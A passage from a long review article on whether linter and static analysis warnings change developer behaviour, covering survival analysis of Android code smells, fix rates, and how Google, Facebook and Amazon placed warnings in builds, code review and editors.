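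ASIDE also asked developers for information that isn't obvious from the code. When it found a sensitive database operation, it asked them to mark the lines that check whether the user has permission. Twelve of the 13 did this correctly when the check existed. But when ASIDE mistakenly asked about an operation that needed no check, only eight responded correctly, and the others marked lines belonging to a different operation. Some participants saw the marking as a chore they had to do for the tool. A linter that relies on such answers could treat unprotected code as safe.

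### What developers say they want

Volunteers for an experiment may like warnings more than their colleagues do. Evidence from Pharo, a programming language with its own editor, is different because the language's maintainers gave a new linter to everyone. Developers had to start Pharo's existing analyser themselves, and only about a quarter used it daily. The new linter, QualityAssistant, ran automatically and showed its warnings below the code. In a survey, 90% of developers found it useful to some extent.

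*Quality-Aware Tooling* (Tymchuk, 2017) reports interviews with 14 of these developers. Eight praised the immediate feedback. Five said QualityAssistant had caught hard-to-spot mistakes, which they estimated could take up to 15 minutes each to find by ordinary debugging. False alarms bothered them less than in a long report on a whole project, because they saw only a few warnings at a time, all about code they were already thinking about. Some disliked warnings about unfinished code, such as a variable they had created but not yet used, while others treated these warnings as a to-do list.

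Tymchuk, Ghafari and Nierstrasz conclude in *JIT Feedback* (2018) that developers adopted QualityAssistant mainly because it came with the editor and ran automatically. That seems plausible, given how few used the older analyser every day. But Tymchuk had built the tool and conducted the interviews, so interviewees may have been polite about it.

Constant exposure to warnings also changed the rules. *When QualityAssistant Meets Pharo*, by Tymchuk, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, reports that the community improved some rules, removed others and added new ones once the warnings were always visible. Showing warnings constantly is a good way to find rules that annoy people, but it is less likely to reveal an outdated threshold like FixDroid's 1,000 repetitions.

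*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Danilova, Naiakshina and Smith, 2020) studied which kinds of security warning developers prefer. The University of Bonn team interviewed 26 professionals and students, held a group discussion with seven researchers and surveyed 50 people who worked in software. Participants looked at pictures of warnings and rated how much they would like each type, how annoying and how easy to miss it would be, and how well it would fit their work. The table gives the average scores. Committing means recording a finished change in the project's history.

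| Type of warning | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Marker beside the code | 16.9 |
| List in a separate panel | 16.6 |
| Message in the compiler's output | 14.7 |
| Warning when committing | 14.7 |
| Warning when committing, with an option to create a task | 14.5 |
| Pop-up window | 12.8 |

Only the differences between pop-ups and the two most popular types were statistically significant. People also disagreed a lot, and 11 of the 50 rated pop-ups above markers. When asked when they wanted warnings, they could pick more than one option, and 64% picked before committing while 42% picked immediately. *Just-in-Time Static Analysis* proposes a compromise. The analyser first shows precise warnings about easily fixed problems near the line being edited, then looks for more complicated problems while the developer deals with those.

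People don't necessarily respond best to the warnings they like most. Respondents to the Bonn survey ranked markers first, but several interviewees admitted they tended to ignore the yellow ones. The developers in FixDroid's first trial didn't notice its highlighting. People like warnings that never interrupt them partly because such warnings are easy to overlook. Danilova and colleagues measured only stated preferences and planned further studies in which developers would use the different types of warning.

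Recruiting programmers for a survey through a commercial service can be unreliable. The researchers paid one to find developers, then asked each person what a few lines of code would print. Of the 129 people it supplied, 96 gave the wrong answer.

### Whether the lesson lasts

Seven of the 14 Pharo developers believed that QualityAssistant had changed their programming habits, and most of the seven said they had learned something new. Experienced programmers who were new to Pharo learned, for example, how to write a condition so that its second half runs only when necessary. These accounts are believable, but people can misjudge their own habits, and nobody compared the code they wrote before and after using the tool.

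The experiments can't show whether warnings help developers improve over time. Nguyen and colleagues called FixDroid a way to teach secure coding, but each participant did each task only once. FixDroid could record good practices as well as mistakes, and the team suggested using these records in a longer study to see whether developers improved.

Developers may also get used to the warnings. Everyone in the PyCrypto experiment was seeing them for the first time, and Gorski and colleagues left the effects of repetition for later work. The fix rate in everyday use could therefore be lower than 73%, even among similar developers making similar mistakes.

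To test whether developers learn from a linter, researchers could let them use one for some weeks, then switch it off and examine their new code. The researchers would need a comparison group that never had the linter, since programmers also improve with practice. They could also give some developers the warnings without quick fixes. Those developers would probably correct fewer mistakes at first, but they might remember more because they would have to work out the fixes themselves.

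## Whether flagged patterns disappear faster from real projects

The experiments with FixDroid and PyCrypto covered a few short tasks. Real projects have commit histories that often go back years, so researchers can look up when a smell appeared in the code and when it disappeared. If warnings work outside experiments, smells that a linter covers should disappear sooner than smells it doesn't.

### How survival analysis works

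Some smells are still in the code when a study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. If a developer added a smell 200 days before the end and nobody removed it, we know only that it lasted at least 200 days. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes smells seem shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to remain.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use of these incomplete cases. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a smell's lifetime T is longer than some time t:

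S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function starts at 1 and never rises. Researchers usually estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method. Whenever a smell disappears, they calculate what share of the smells still under observation survived that moment, then multiply these shares together.

Suppose a project has ten smells, and two disappear after 100 days, leaving 80%. Another four are 200 days old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation at that point. One of the remaining four disappears after 300 days. The estimated chance of surviving past 300 days is 80% × 3/4, or 60%. Leaving out the four censored smells from the start would have given 50%, and assuming they all lasted past 300 days would have given 70%.

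### Smells that Android Lint covers

*On the Survival of Android Code Smells in the Wild* (Habchi, Rouvoy and Moha, 2019) applied this method to 324 open-source Android apps, tracing 180,013 instances of eight smells. All eight concern performance rather than security. A leaking inner class, for example, can keep data in memory after the app has finished with it. A member ignoring method uses none of its object's data and would run slightly faster if the programmer declared it static.

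Android Lint covers four of the eight types and gives each a priority from 1 to 10. Habchi and colleagues found that the covered smells disappeared sooner than the others, and the higher-priority ones soonest. They took this to confirm that linters help with performance problems.

The results in their own tables are less clear. They measured each smell's lifetime in days and in commits, counting only commits that changed the file containing it.

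| Smell | Lint priority | Instances | Removed | Median days | Median commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating objects while drawing | 9 | 93 | 70% | 347 | 3 |
| Leaking inner class | 6 | 98,751 | 71% | 370 | 10 |
| Using a HashMap for small sets | 4 | 3,944 | 63% | 625 | 8 |
| Drawing the same pixels repeatedly | 3 | 514 | 59% | 1,007 | 7 |
| Member ignoring method | Not covered | 72,228 | 93% | 602 | 6 |
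| No response to low memory | Not covered | 4,198 | 60% | 765 | 11 |
| Drawing without the graphics chip | Not covered | 267 | 55% | 1,516 | 16 |
| Cache size set without checking memory | Not covered | 18 | 61% | 395 | 11 |

(The paper prints 35% for drawing without the graphics chip, but its counts, 147 of 267, give 55%.)

Leaking inner classes make up 96% of the covered smells, and member ignoring methods make up 94% of the uncovered ones. Comparing covered with uncovered smells therefore mostly means comparing these two, which differ in many ways besides whether Android Lint checks for them.

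The result also depends on the measure. The typical leaking inner class lasted 370 days, compared with 602 for a member ignoring method, but it survived more commits to its file, ten compared with six. This may be because leaking inner classes tend to be in files that developers edit more often, in which case they would disappear in fewer days with or without a linter. Developers also removed a smaller share of leaking inner classes, 71% compared with 93%, but this is the weakest of the three measures because it doesn't account for how long the researchers could follow each smell.

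The evidence on priority is equally thin, because each priority level contains only one type of smell. Four types would fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24. When the time to disappearance is measured in commits, the top-priority smell still disappears first, but the other three disappear in the reverse of the expected order.

Habchi and colleagues also report that smells in inner classes disappear sooner than smells in methods or whole classes. Of the eight smells, only the leaking inner class occurs in inner classes, so the same 98,751 instances support both this finding and the one about Android Lint. The data can't show whether these instances disappear sooner because of Android Lint, because they are in inner classes, or for some other reason.

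### How the smells went away

Habchi and colleagues suspected that many removals were accidental. Three quarters of the smells disappeared within 34 commits to the file containing them, and removal was faster in larger projects, where more people were changing the code.

The same team tested this idea by reading 561 commits that removed a smell. Habchi, Moha and Rouvoy (2020), in *Android Code Smells*, report that 98% of the leaking inner classes in the sample disappeared because a developer deleted the class. In 85% of cases, member ignoring methods disappeared because a developer extended the method, which had often been empty, with code that used the object's data. No developer made the recommended repair, which is to declare the method static.

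So the difference between 370 and 602 days mostly reflects how long developers take to delete one kind of code and to finish writing another, and it is almost no evidence of how they respond to warnings.

A few removals looked deliberate, and they suggest that Android Lint prompted them. Nine of the 40 removals of object creation while drawing, the smell with the highest priority, looked intentional, and six of the commit messages mentioned the problem. Some of these commits also deleted a suppression, so someone had silenced the warning before the fix. The only other apparent repair in the sample concerned repeated drawing of the same pixels, which Android Lint also covers. That is ten repairs among 561 removals, and the share among all removals is probably much smaller because the sample deliberately included extra cases of the rare smells.

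The researchers also emailed 340 developers who had removed smells, and 25 replied. Averaged across the smells, 43% of respondents recognised the problem and 19% said they had repaired it intentionally. Three credited code analysis tools. One of the three said the tools' explanations help programmers avoid such problems in future, which would be the fifth step of the feedback loop.

These answers may overstate how often developers make intentional repairs. For leaking inner classes, 32% of the developers reported an intentional repair, but the researchers found no clear case among the 96 removals they read. The developers may have been remembering other projects or trying to look conscientious.

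Looking at who removes code smells is another way to look for deliberate repairs. Habchi, Moha and Rouvoy (2019), in *The Rise of Android Code Smells*, counted the smells that each of the 4,525 developers of the same apps added and removed. Of the 1,414 who removed at least one, 1,269 also added at least one. The rank correlation between the number of smells a developer added and the number they removed was 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Adjusting for each developer's number of commits reduced it to 0.77.

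At least three quarters of newcomers (people with fewer than three commits in a project) added no smells, while the median regular contributor added about one for every five commits.

Habchi and colleagues argued that someone who knowingly removes a smell wouldn't keep adding it elsewhere, so the removals must be unintentional. That is plausible, but their totals of smells added and removed can't establish it. Suppose a developer adds 20 smells, reads a warning about them, then removes all 20 and never adds another. That developer would have the same totals as one who added and removed 20 by accident. To tell these apart, researchers would need to check whether people stop adding a smell after they first remove it.

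### Running Android Lint on old versions

The smell counts so far come from the researchers' own detector. For *Characterizing the evolution of statically-detectable performance issues of Android apps*, Das, Di Penta and Malavolta (2020) ran Android Lint on every commit they could analyse from 724 apps and found performance warnings in 316 of the apps.

The number of warnings also casts doubt on the earlier comparison. Das and colleagues got only 320 warnings about leaking handlers, a particular kind of inner class, and 376 about HashMaps. Habchi and colleagues had found 98,751 leaking inner classes and 3,944 uses of HashMaps in fewer than half as many apps. Differences in app size may explain part of the gap, but Android Lint's rules are probably also much narrower than the researchers' definitions. If so, most of the smells counted as covered by the linter may never have triggered a warning.

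Of the 2,400 warnings that Das and colleagues followed, 45% were still there at the end. The other 55% disappeared because someone changed or deleted the flagged code. This is only loosely a fix rate, because some of the developers may never have seen the warnings, especially since the researchers switched checks back on where a project had disabled them.

Priority made no obvious difference here. Half of the warnings about creating objects while drawing, which have a priority of 9, disappeared. The lowest-priority warning, which concerns `FloatMath`, disappeared most often, at 72%. Android developers once used `FloatMath` functions to make calculations faster, but newer versions of Android run the ordinary functions faster, and Google deprecated `FloatMath`. Developers therefore had a good reason to replace it even if they never used a linter.

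Many of the repairs were simple. Developers closed a database result after reading it, replaced `FloatMath` with the standard functions, or created an object once instead of every time the screen was drawn. Das and colleagues found that developers mentioned the problem in commit messages for only 143 of the 1,314 warnings that disappeared, or 11%. For 117 of these, they mentioned nothing else, so some developers probably set aside time to fix performance problems.

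The 11% is approximate because it comes from a keyword search. One of the paper's examples of a documented drawing repair is a commit message about a crash, which matched because it contained the word "Draw". The search may also have missed some deliberate repairs, because developers don't describe everything they do in commit messages.

Das and colleagues calculated lifetimes only for warnings that disappeared, which makes the lifetimes look short. Their median lifetime for warnings about creating objects while drawing was 12 days, compared with 347 days in the study that allowed for censoring. Shape of Code's *The lifetime of performance coding issues* applies the Kaplan–Meier method to the Das data, using apps with at least five warnings. About 15% of the problems disappeared on the day they appeared and about 30% by the eighth day. The number remaining then fell slowly for two years,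 after which very few disappeared.

The early drop could come from developers responding to warnings about code they had just written. But developers also rewrite new code more than old code, so the curve would look much the same without a linter.

A more basic limitation is that project histories don't include smells that developers fix before committing, such as when a warning appears in the editor. A linter that worked very well could make smells appear to last longer, because the only ones left to study would be those that developers had missed or decided to keep. Researchers therefore need to count how many smells enter the code, as well as how long they stay.

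### Comparing projects with and without a linter

It would be more informative to follow the same smells in projects that use a linter and projects that don't. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski came close to this in *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019), which covered 54 Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation, some with up to 17 years of history. They ran PMD, a linter for Java, on old versions of each project and checked when the project had included PMD in its build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program.

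Warnings per line of code fell over the years, mainly because programmers changed their style, such as where they put braces and how they named things. But having PMD in the build made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to this trend. Developers could have run PMD in their editors without leaving a record, so some projects that seemed not to use it may have used it.

Trautsch and colleagues also list fix rates of 0.5% to 36.3% from four earlier studies. These rates are far below the 73% in the PyCrypto experiment, though the studies covered different tools and many trivial warnings. The paper cites two studies that found no change over time in the number of security warnings per line of code.

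Recent research on AI tools uses a stronger design that would also suit studies of linters. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) tracks monthly static analysis warnings in open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. It concludes that development sped up in the short term but the code became more complex in the long term.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compares Java projects that adopted coding agents with projects that never did. It also tests a false adoption date, earlier than the real one, and finds no effect there. An effect at that date would have suggested that the projects were already changing for some other reason.

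To test a linter, researchers could run the same rules on projects that adopted it and projects that didn't, including the years before adoption. If warnings work, new code smells should become rarer after a project turns the linter on, with no such change in the other projects.

### Whether fewer warnings mean fewer defects

Even if a linter reduces the number of warnings, the software may not work any better. In the 2019 Göttingen study, projects had fewer defects for their size when PMD was in the build. But PMD had hardly affected the number of warnings, so it probably did not prevent many defects by getting developers to clear warnings. Careful teams may just be more likely both to use a linter and to test their code thoroughly.

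In *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2023) looked at defects more directly, using 1,723 bugs from 23 Apache projects. Commits that fix a bug often contain unrelated changes, so the researchers used only lines that at least three of four people had labelled as part of the fix. They then traced the faulty code back to the change that introduced it, and compared the number of PMD warnings per line in the changed file with the number in the whole project at that time.

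Files in which developers introduced bugs unexpectedly had fewer warnings per line than the rest of the project, but so did recently edited files in general. Warnings per line had been falling for years, and much of the older code that nobody had touched still had many.

It is fairer to compare files with new bugs to other files that developers were changing. The median file with a new bug had 3.0 fewer warnings per 100 lines than its project as a whole, while the median for other changes was 4.4 fewer. Buggy changes were therefore associated with slightly more warnings, but the difference is tiny in projects that typically had 40 to 80 warnings per 100 lines. In a random pair with one file of each kind, the file with the new bug would have the higher figure only about 52.5% of the time, or 55% when counting only the 49 rules that a popular build tool enables by default.

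The link is weak partly because many PMD rules are about readability. Bug-introducing changes most often added warnings about classes that depend too closely on each other, followed by warnings about variables that the programmer could have declared constant. Neither is likely to identify a particular bug. Trautsch and colleagues acknowledge that the study may also underestimate the value of linters, because developers could have fixed the most useful warnings before committing their code.

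Trautsch and colleagues describe two studies by other researchers that checked whether static analysers flag known bugs. In one, three tools together found only 27 of 594 bugs. The other tested PMD and two more tools. PMD was among the two that performed best, but its warnings were often very generic. A developer could make the change that a generic warning recommends on a faulty line and still leave the bug in place.

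## When and where the warning appears

Project histories rarely record whether a developer saw a warning, let alone where or when. Large software companies can find out more, because they control their programmers' tools and can change where the same warnings appear. Google and Facebook have published accounts of doing this, and the first attempt failed at both companies.

### FindBugs at Google

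FindBugs is a static analyser for Java that looks for blatant mistakes, such as a method that only calls itself and so never finishes. *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008) reports that Google had found and fixed more than 70 of these. But it was difficult to get developers to respond to the warnings, and a small team at Google tried three ways to do so.

In 2006, a team at Google began running FindBugs on the company's Java code every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few developers visited the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, checking it was outside their usual work, and they had trouble telling new problems from old ones. The database also couldn't match warnings across versions of a file, so developers couldn't tell whether a warning still applied. Ayewah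 and colleagues thought stale warnings discouraged developers more than false alarms did.

In the second attempt, two engineers spent half their time reading the warnings and filing bug reports about the important ones. According to early results in *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007), the engineers reviewed 1,307 warnings and reported 938, and developers fixed 651, or 69% of those reported. That is a high rate for reports that arrived outside developers' normal work. But filing a report often took more effort than fixing the code, and two people couldn't keep up as Google grew.

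In May 2009, Google had hundreds of engineers review FindBugs warnings during a "Fixit" week. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but only 640 were fixed, or 16% of those reviewed. The equivalent figure for the two engineers earlier was 50%. They probably did better because they chose which warnings to review and increasingly favoured the kinds that developers tended to fix. Many of the Fixit warnings were about real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

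The third attempt showed FindBugs warnings as comments during code review, when another developer reads and approves each change before it enters the shared code. In 2008, the team considered this a success because more than 200 people had confirmed or suppressed thousands of warnings in six months, though suppressing a warning doesn't fix the code. Google dropped the system in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. Too many warnings had seemed useless, and developers had lost confidence in them.

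Developers could also choose which warnings to see, so one person might clean up a problem while a colleague who had hidden the warning kept introducing it. By 2014, only 35 developers at Google were still using FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them used it just once that year.

### Warnings turned into build errors

Google's C++ team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, even though programmers build their code many times a day and so have many chances to see them. An error is much harder to ignore because it stops the build.

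However, a new error also stops the build for anyone whose code already contains the flagged pattern, even if that code has worked for years. The C++ team therefore cleaned up the existing code before turning on each error. Google then built Error Prone, which does the same for Java.

Error Prone's first check concerned a safety test that programmers write as `checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")`. This line stops the program with the message "uid was null" if the value `uid` is missing. If the programmer swaps the two items, the program tests whether the message is missing. It never is, so the test always passes. Google introduces a check like this in four steps:

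1. Error Prone searches the whole codebase and generates a correction for each case.
2. Another tool splits the corrections into small changes, tests them and sends each one to the team that owns the code.
3. The owners review and approve the changes.
4. Once no cases remain, Google turns the check into a build error, so nobody can add the mistake again.

When Google surveyed developers who had received these corrections, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. The people who write the check do most of the work, which probably helps explain the good reception.

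Google also asked two groups of developers how serious the problems were: those who had recently run into one of these build errors, and those who had received a correction for the same problem in code already in the shared codebase. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems and 6% critical, compared with 21% and 0% in the second group.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the gap to a "survivor effect". If the swapped safety test lets a missing value through and the program crashes during testing, the developer will probably fix the mistake before the code enters the shared codebase. The swapped tests that survive are mostly ones that have never caused trouble. The mistakes a rule finds in old code are therefore less important than those the same rule finds in new code.

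The survivor effect is probably real, but the survey can't show how much of the gap it explains. Someone whose build has just stopped may take the problem more seriously than someone who receives a correction to a working program. The two groups also rated different code, so their answers reflect both how serious the mistakes were and how the developers learned of them.

### Tricorder and code review

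Many useful checks are too uncertain for a build error. Google shows these in code review through a system called Tricorder, described by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*. It works like this:

1. A developer sends a change for review. Tricorder immediately runs the checks that need only the changed files, such as one for lines longer than 80 characters.
2. It works out which programs the change affects and runs checks that use this information. One of them warns if the change affects an unusually large number of programs.
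3. It builds the affected code and runs the checks that need the full syntax tree, including the type of each value.
4. It posts the results as comments, which both the author and the reviewer can see. Most checks comment only on lines that the author has changed.
5. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a warning. If the warning includes a quick fix, the author can preview and apply it. Either of them can click "Not useful" to complain to the people who maintain the check.

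Reviewers usually don't approve a change until the author has dealt with all the comments, so the author can't easily ignore a "Please fix".

Review comments can meet looser requirements than build errors, because an unwarranted comment wastes a little time but an unwarranted build error stops someone from working.

| | Build error | Review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
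| Fix | Easy, preferably automatic | May take more thought |
| Problems covered | Incorrect code only | Also style and simplification |
| Existing cases | Google fixes them first | Can stay in the code |
| Time allowed | Adds less than 5% to the build | Usually 5 to 10 minutes at most |

Some checks are correct but would be annoying during a build. For example, a programmer looking for a bug may temporarily disable a block of code, and an error about unreachable code would get in the way. When the programmer later sends the code for review, a reminder about the disabled block is useful.

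Tricorder's maintainers use the clicks to find noisy checks. They calculate a "not-useful rate" for each one:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

In early 2018, Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks, 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 3,000 "Apply fix" clicks a day, so about 3% of these clicks were "Not useful". In 2015, a check whose "Not useful" rate reached 10% went on probation, and its maintainer had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately. The 2018 account describes a stricter rule, under which the team disabled a check above 10% until its maintainer improved it, though the team rarely had to remove one permanently. One of the engineers had originally picked the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily".

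A check for mistakes in Java documentation had improved enough to get below the limit, but in mid-2014 a bug made complaints rise sharply. Its maintainer used the complaints and click records to find the cause, and released a fix nine weeks later. Another warning was correct but confusing. A function accepted only one kind of placeholder in its text, and developers who had used other kinds kept reporting the warning as wrong. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to name the placeholder that worked.

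The not-useful rate misses effective false positives that developers ignore without clicking. In 2015, Tricorder produced about 93,000 results a day, which drew only 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the results concerned unchanged lines and stayed hidden, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest developers had seen. Google later put Tricorder's effective false positives at just under 5%. If that figure comes from clicks, as seems likely, the real share could be much higher. Clicks also miss some successes, because many authors fix a problem before the reviewer sees it or make the change in their own editor.

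The amount of flagged code is better evidence that Tricorder changed what developers did. The number of unnecessary `.get()` calls in Google's C++ code fell sharply after a check for them began appearing in reviews. For several other checks, the number of flagged cases also fell or stopped growing. The checks where it only stopped growing usually required more complicated fixes. Sadowski and colleagues think developers learned to avoid the flagged patterns and also cleaned up old cases. There was no comparison group, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why several of these counts fell or stopped growing after the checks appeared.

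Tricorder shows warnings during code review, as the third FindBugs attempt did, so that placement alone can't explain why only Tricorder lasted. Results from the FindBugs system were often late or out of date, and each developer could filter them differently. Tricorder concentrates on changed lines, and its settings can be changed only for a whole project. When Google removed personal settings, developers complained about bad warnings they had previously hidden. Some of these came from the C++ linter, which had been checking files written in another language, Objective-C.

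### Infer at Facebook

Facebook had a similar experience with its deeper analyser, Infer. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code in Facebook's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the reports by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* puts the fix rate near zero, even though the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

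The team then had Infer comment on code changes during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false alarm rate hadn't changed. Slides for the talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* date the increase to 2014.

Infer had to be fast enough to comment before a review was over. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues report in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that a full analysis could take more than four hours. Facebook therefore saved the results of each nightly run. When a developer submitted a change, Infer had to analyse only the changed functions and those that depended on them, which took minutes.

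Facebook's developers gave two explanations for the improvement. First, developers are already thinking about the flagged code during review, whereas a report about old code makes them stop their current task and work out what that code does. Second, the report is more likely to reach the right person during review, when whoever wrote the change is waiting for comments, than later, when that person may have left the company.

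Both explanations are plausible, but the timing wasn't the only difference. The nightly run reported problems anywhere in the app, while the review comments normally covered only problems the new change introduced. Because of the survivor effect, the old problems were probably less serious on average. Reviewers could also see the comments, which put some pressure on authors to respond. The article doesn't separate these effects or give the number of reports used to calculate the 70%. The nightly trial was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

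In Google's second FindBugs attempt, developers fixed 69% of the reported bugs even though they received the reports outside code review. FindBugs warnings are usually simple, and most can be understood by reading a few lines, whereas an Infer report may involve a chain of functions. A report about old code can therefore lead to a fix if it is easy to understand and someone has checked that the bug is worth fixing. Getting bugs fixed at scale is much easier in code review, because nobody has to choose the warnings or find the right developer by hand.

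### Warnings in the editor

An editor can show a warning before code review. But some analyses are too slow to keep up with typing, so companies often run them on remote computers and show the results on a web page. In *IDE Support for Cloud-Based Static Analyses*, Luo, Schäf and colleagues tested whether it helps to show these results in the editor.

Researchers built an editor plug-in for CodeGuru Reviewer, an Amazon analyser, and compared it with the tool's web page. Thirty-two Amazon developers each used both versions, in separate sessions of up to 30 minutes. In each session, they tried to fix eight problems in a small Java program. They could check their work by rerunning the analysis, which took about three minutes.

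| | Editor | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses run | 117 | 36 |
| Problems fixed, out of 256 | 157 | 157 |
| Participants who ran out of time | 20 | 21 |

Developers ran the analysis three times as often in the editor but fixed the same number of problems. The two versions also did not differ significantly in time per fix or in how usable developers found them.

One reason may be that people expect an editor to respond immediately. In earlier interviews, developers who used CodeGuru Reviewer guessed that it took a few seconds, although they used it in reviews, where it takes minutes. During the test, some participants clicked a button that displayed the latest results, thinking it would check their fixes. Instead, it hid all warnings in any file they had changed, so a warning could disappear while the problem was still there. Participants clicked this button 318 times and the button that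 started a new analysis 84 times.

The experiment provides little evidence about which place gets developers' attention better, because the participants' only task was to fix the warnings. At Google and Facebook, the main difficulty was getting people to look at warnings while they were busy with something else. A plug-in designed by professionals might also have done better than the researchers' prototype.

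### Choosing a place

Editors suit fast checks that can judge a line without much context, such as FixDroid's warning about an http address. But a check for unused code can be a nuisance while the code is unfinished, as some Pharo developers complained. A company whose programmers use many editors also has to make the same check work in all of them, which is why Google couldn't rely on editors to reach everyone.

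A build error reaches everyone who builds the code, and the problem can't return while the check stays on. The fix rate is high almost by definition, because developers can't continue until they deal with the error. A high fix rate is therefore weak evidence that they agree with the rule.

Warnings shown in code review come later, when the developer may already have built other code on top of the mistake. But the analyser has several minutes to examine the whole change. Google also points out that authors who want to ignore a warning have to convince their reviewer. Code review suits checks that need some judgement, provided that someone reviews the code. Google can also block a change from entering the codebase if it fails a particular check. Some teams request this for rules that never raise false alarms.

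Reports on a whole codebase work better for people whose job is to read them than for developers, who ignored Infer's nightly results. Facebook's security engineers use an analyser called Zoncolan to search all of the website's code for ways an attacker could reach private data or functions. They examine the results and send the real problems to the responsible teams. Zoncolan also checks new changes, but only about a third of its problem categories are reliable enough for this. Less certain results go to a security engineer before the author of the change has to deal with them. Over six months, this system led to fixes for 122 severe problems in existing code and prevented 211 in new changes.

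### What the fix rate hides

Fix rates are convenient for comparing these systems, but they favour rules with easy fixes. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues give an example from Amazon in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. Developers usually respond to a warning about a password written in the code, because moving it elsewhere is fairly simple. They respond much less often to a warning about weak encryption, because another system may rely on the same encryption method and stop working if only one side changes.

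The fix rate doesn't measure a warning's importance either. Developers at Facebook fixed about 50% of the problems that Infer reported in code running in parallel, compared with over 70% of its earlier reports, but they valued these warnings because such bugs are very hard to find by other means. A company that judged its rules only by fix rate might keep the password rule and drop more useful ones.

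The fix rate also misses what people learn. Suppose a developer can't change the encryption in an old project but uses a stronger method in the next one. The first project counts as a failure, and the second doesn't count at all because it triggers no warning. To measure this learning, Luo and colleagues checked the next code each developer wrote to which the same rule applied, and counted it as a "true negative" if it followed the rule.

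They followed developers at Amazon for up to 12 months using five rules. One rule warns when a program opens certain files or folders and doesn't close them afterwards, which can eventually make it crash. Of the 246 developers who got this warning, 142 fixed the problem during the same review, a fix rate of 58%. Only 62 of the 246 later submitted another change to which the rule applied:

| Next relevant change | Developers |
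|---|---|
| Followed the rule from the start | 48 |
| Got a warning and fixed the problem | 4 |
| Got a warning and left the problem | 10 |

Only four of the 14 developers who got a second warning fixed the problem, so the fix rate fell from 58% to 29%. But 77% of the developers now followed the rule without a warning, so the lower fix rate doesn't mean the rule had become less useful. Luo and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a rule soon stop triggering it, so later warnings go mostly to people who disagree.

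The results varied a lot between rules. One rule asks developers to name the expected owner of a storage location, to avoid saving data in the wrong place. Among developers with at least three relevant changes after their first warning, 81% neither followed this rule nor fixed its warnings most of the time. For the rule about unclosed files, the figure was 19%. Developers sometimes can't know who owns a storage location, so the ownership rule may be hard to follow even for someone who understands it.

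These figures are suggestive, but they don't show that developers learned from the warnings, because the researchers began following each developer only after that person had made the mistake. If developers closed their files 77% of the time and never learned from warnings, each would enter the study after forgetting once, then have a 77% chance of getting it right the next time, as in the table. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know how often the same developers followed the rule before their first warning.

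## Why developers ignore warnings

The Amazon developers who kept breaking the storage ownership rule may have disagreed with it, misunderstood it, or had no way to find out who the owner was. Code review records don't show which. Researchers who want to know why developers ignore warnings have mostly asked them.

### What developers say

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis was useful, but they had many complaints.

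| Subject of complaint | Developers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool's settings | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The output, including false alarms and long lists | 14 |
| Using the tool in a team | 9 |

These figures count everyone who said something negative about a subject, so they don't show which problem most often led people to ignore a warning. They also don't count false alarms separately. Some participants said that false alarms and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented their results better.

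JavaScript developers have somewhat different complaints. Tómasdóttir, Aniche and van Deursen (2020), in *The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice*, studied ESLint, the most popular JavaScript linter. They interviewed 15 developers from well-known open-source projects, examined the settings of 9,548 projects and surveyed 337 developers. Nearly everyone who had used a linter said they did so to keep code consistent (97%) and to prevent errors (93%). The most common difficulty, which 47% had experienced, was agreeing on the rules as a team.

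About a third of developers called false alarms a challenge, yet developers said they didn't come across them often. Tómasdóttir and colleagues suggest that most ESLint rules are too simple to cause false alarms, and that users switch off the ones that don't suit them. Both explanations are plausible, but this study and the 2013 interviews included few people who had given up on linters, and those people might have complained more about false alarms.

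Earlier studies had found that Android developers rarely use linters to look for performance problems and tend to wait until the problems appear. Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced Android developers for *On Adopting Linters to Deal with Performance Concerns in Android Apps* (2018). In the thesis *Understanding Mobile-Specific Code Smells* (2019), which also draws on the project histories described earlier, Habchi attributes these smells to ignorance and oversight and rejects the idea that developers knowingly put other work first.

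If that is right, many developers leave performance problems in their code because they don't know the problems exist, not because they ignore warnings, and a linter could help by telling them. But project histories are weak evidence of what people were thinking, and the thesis also found flaws in the way researchers define these smells. Some can be detected accurately only by running the app, and a developer who leaves such a smell in place may be right to do so.

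### Four reasons to leave a warning alone

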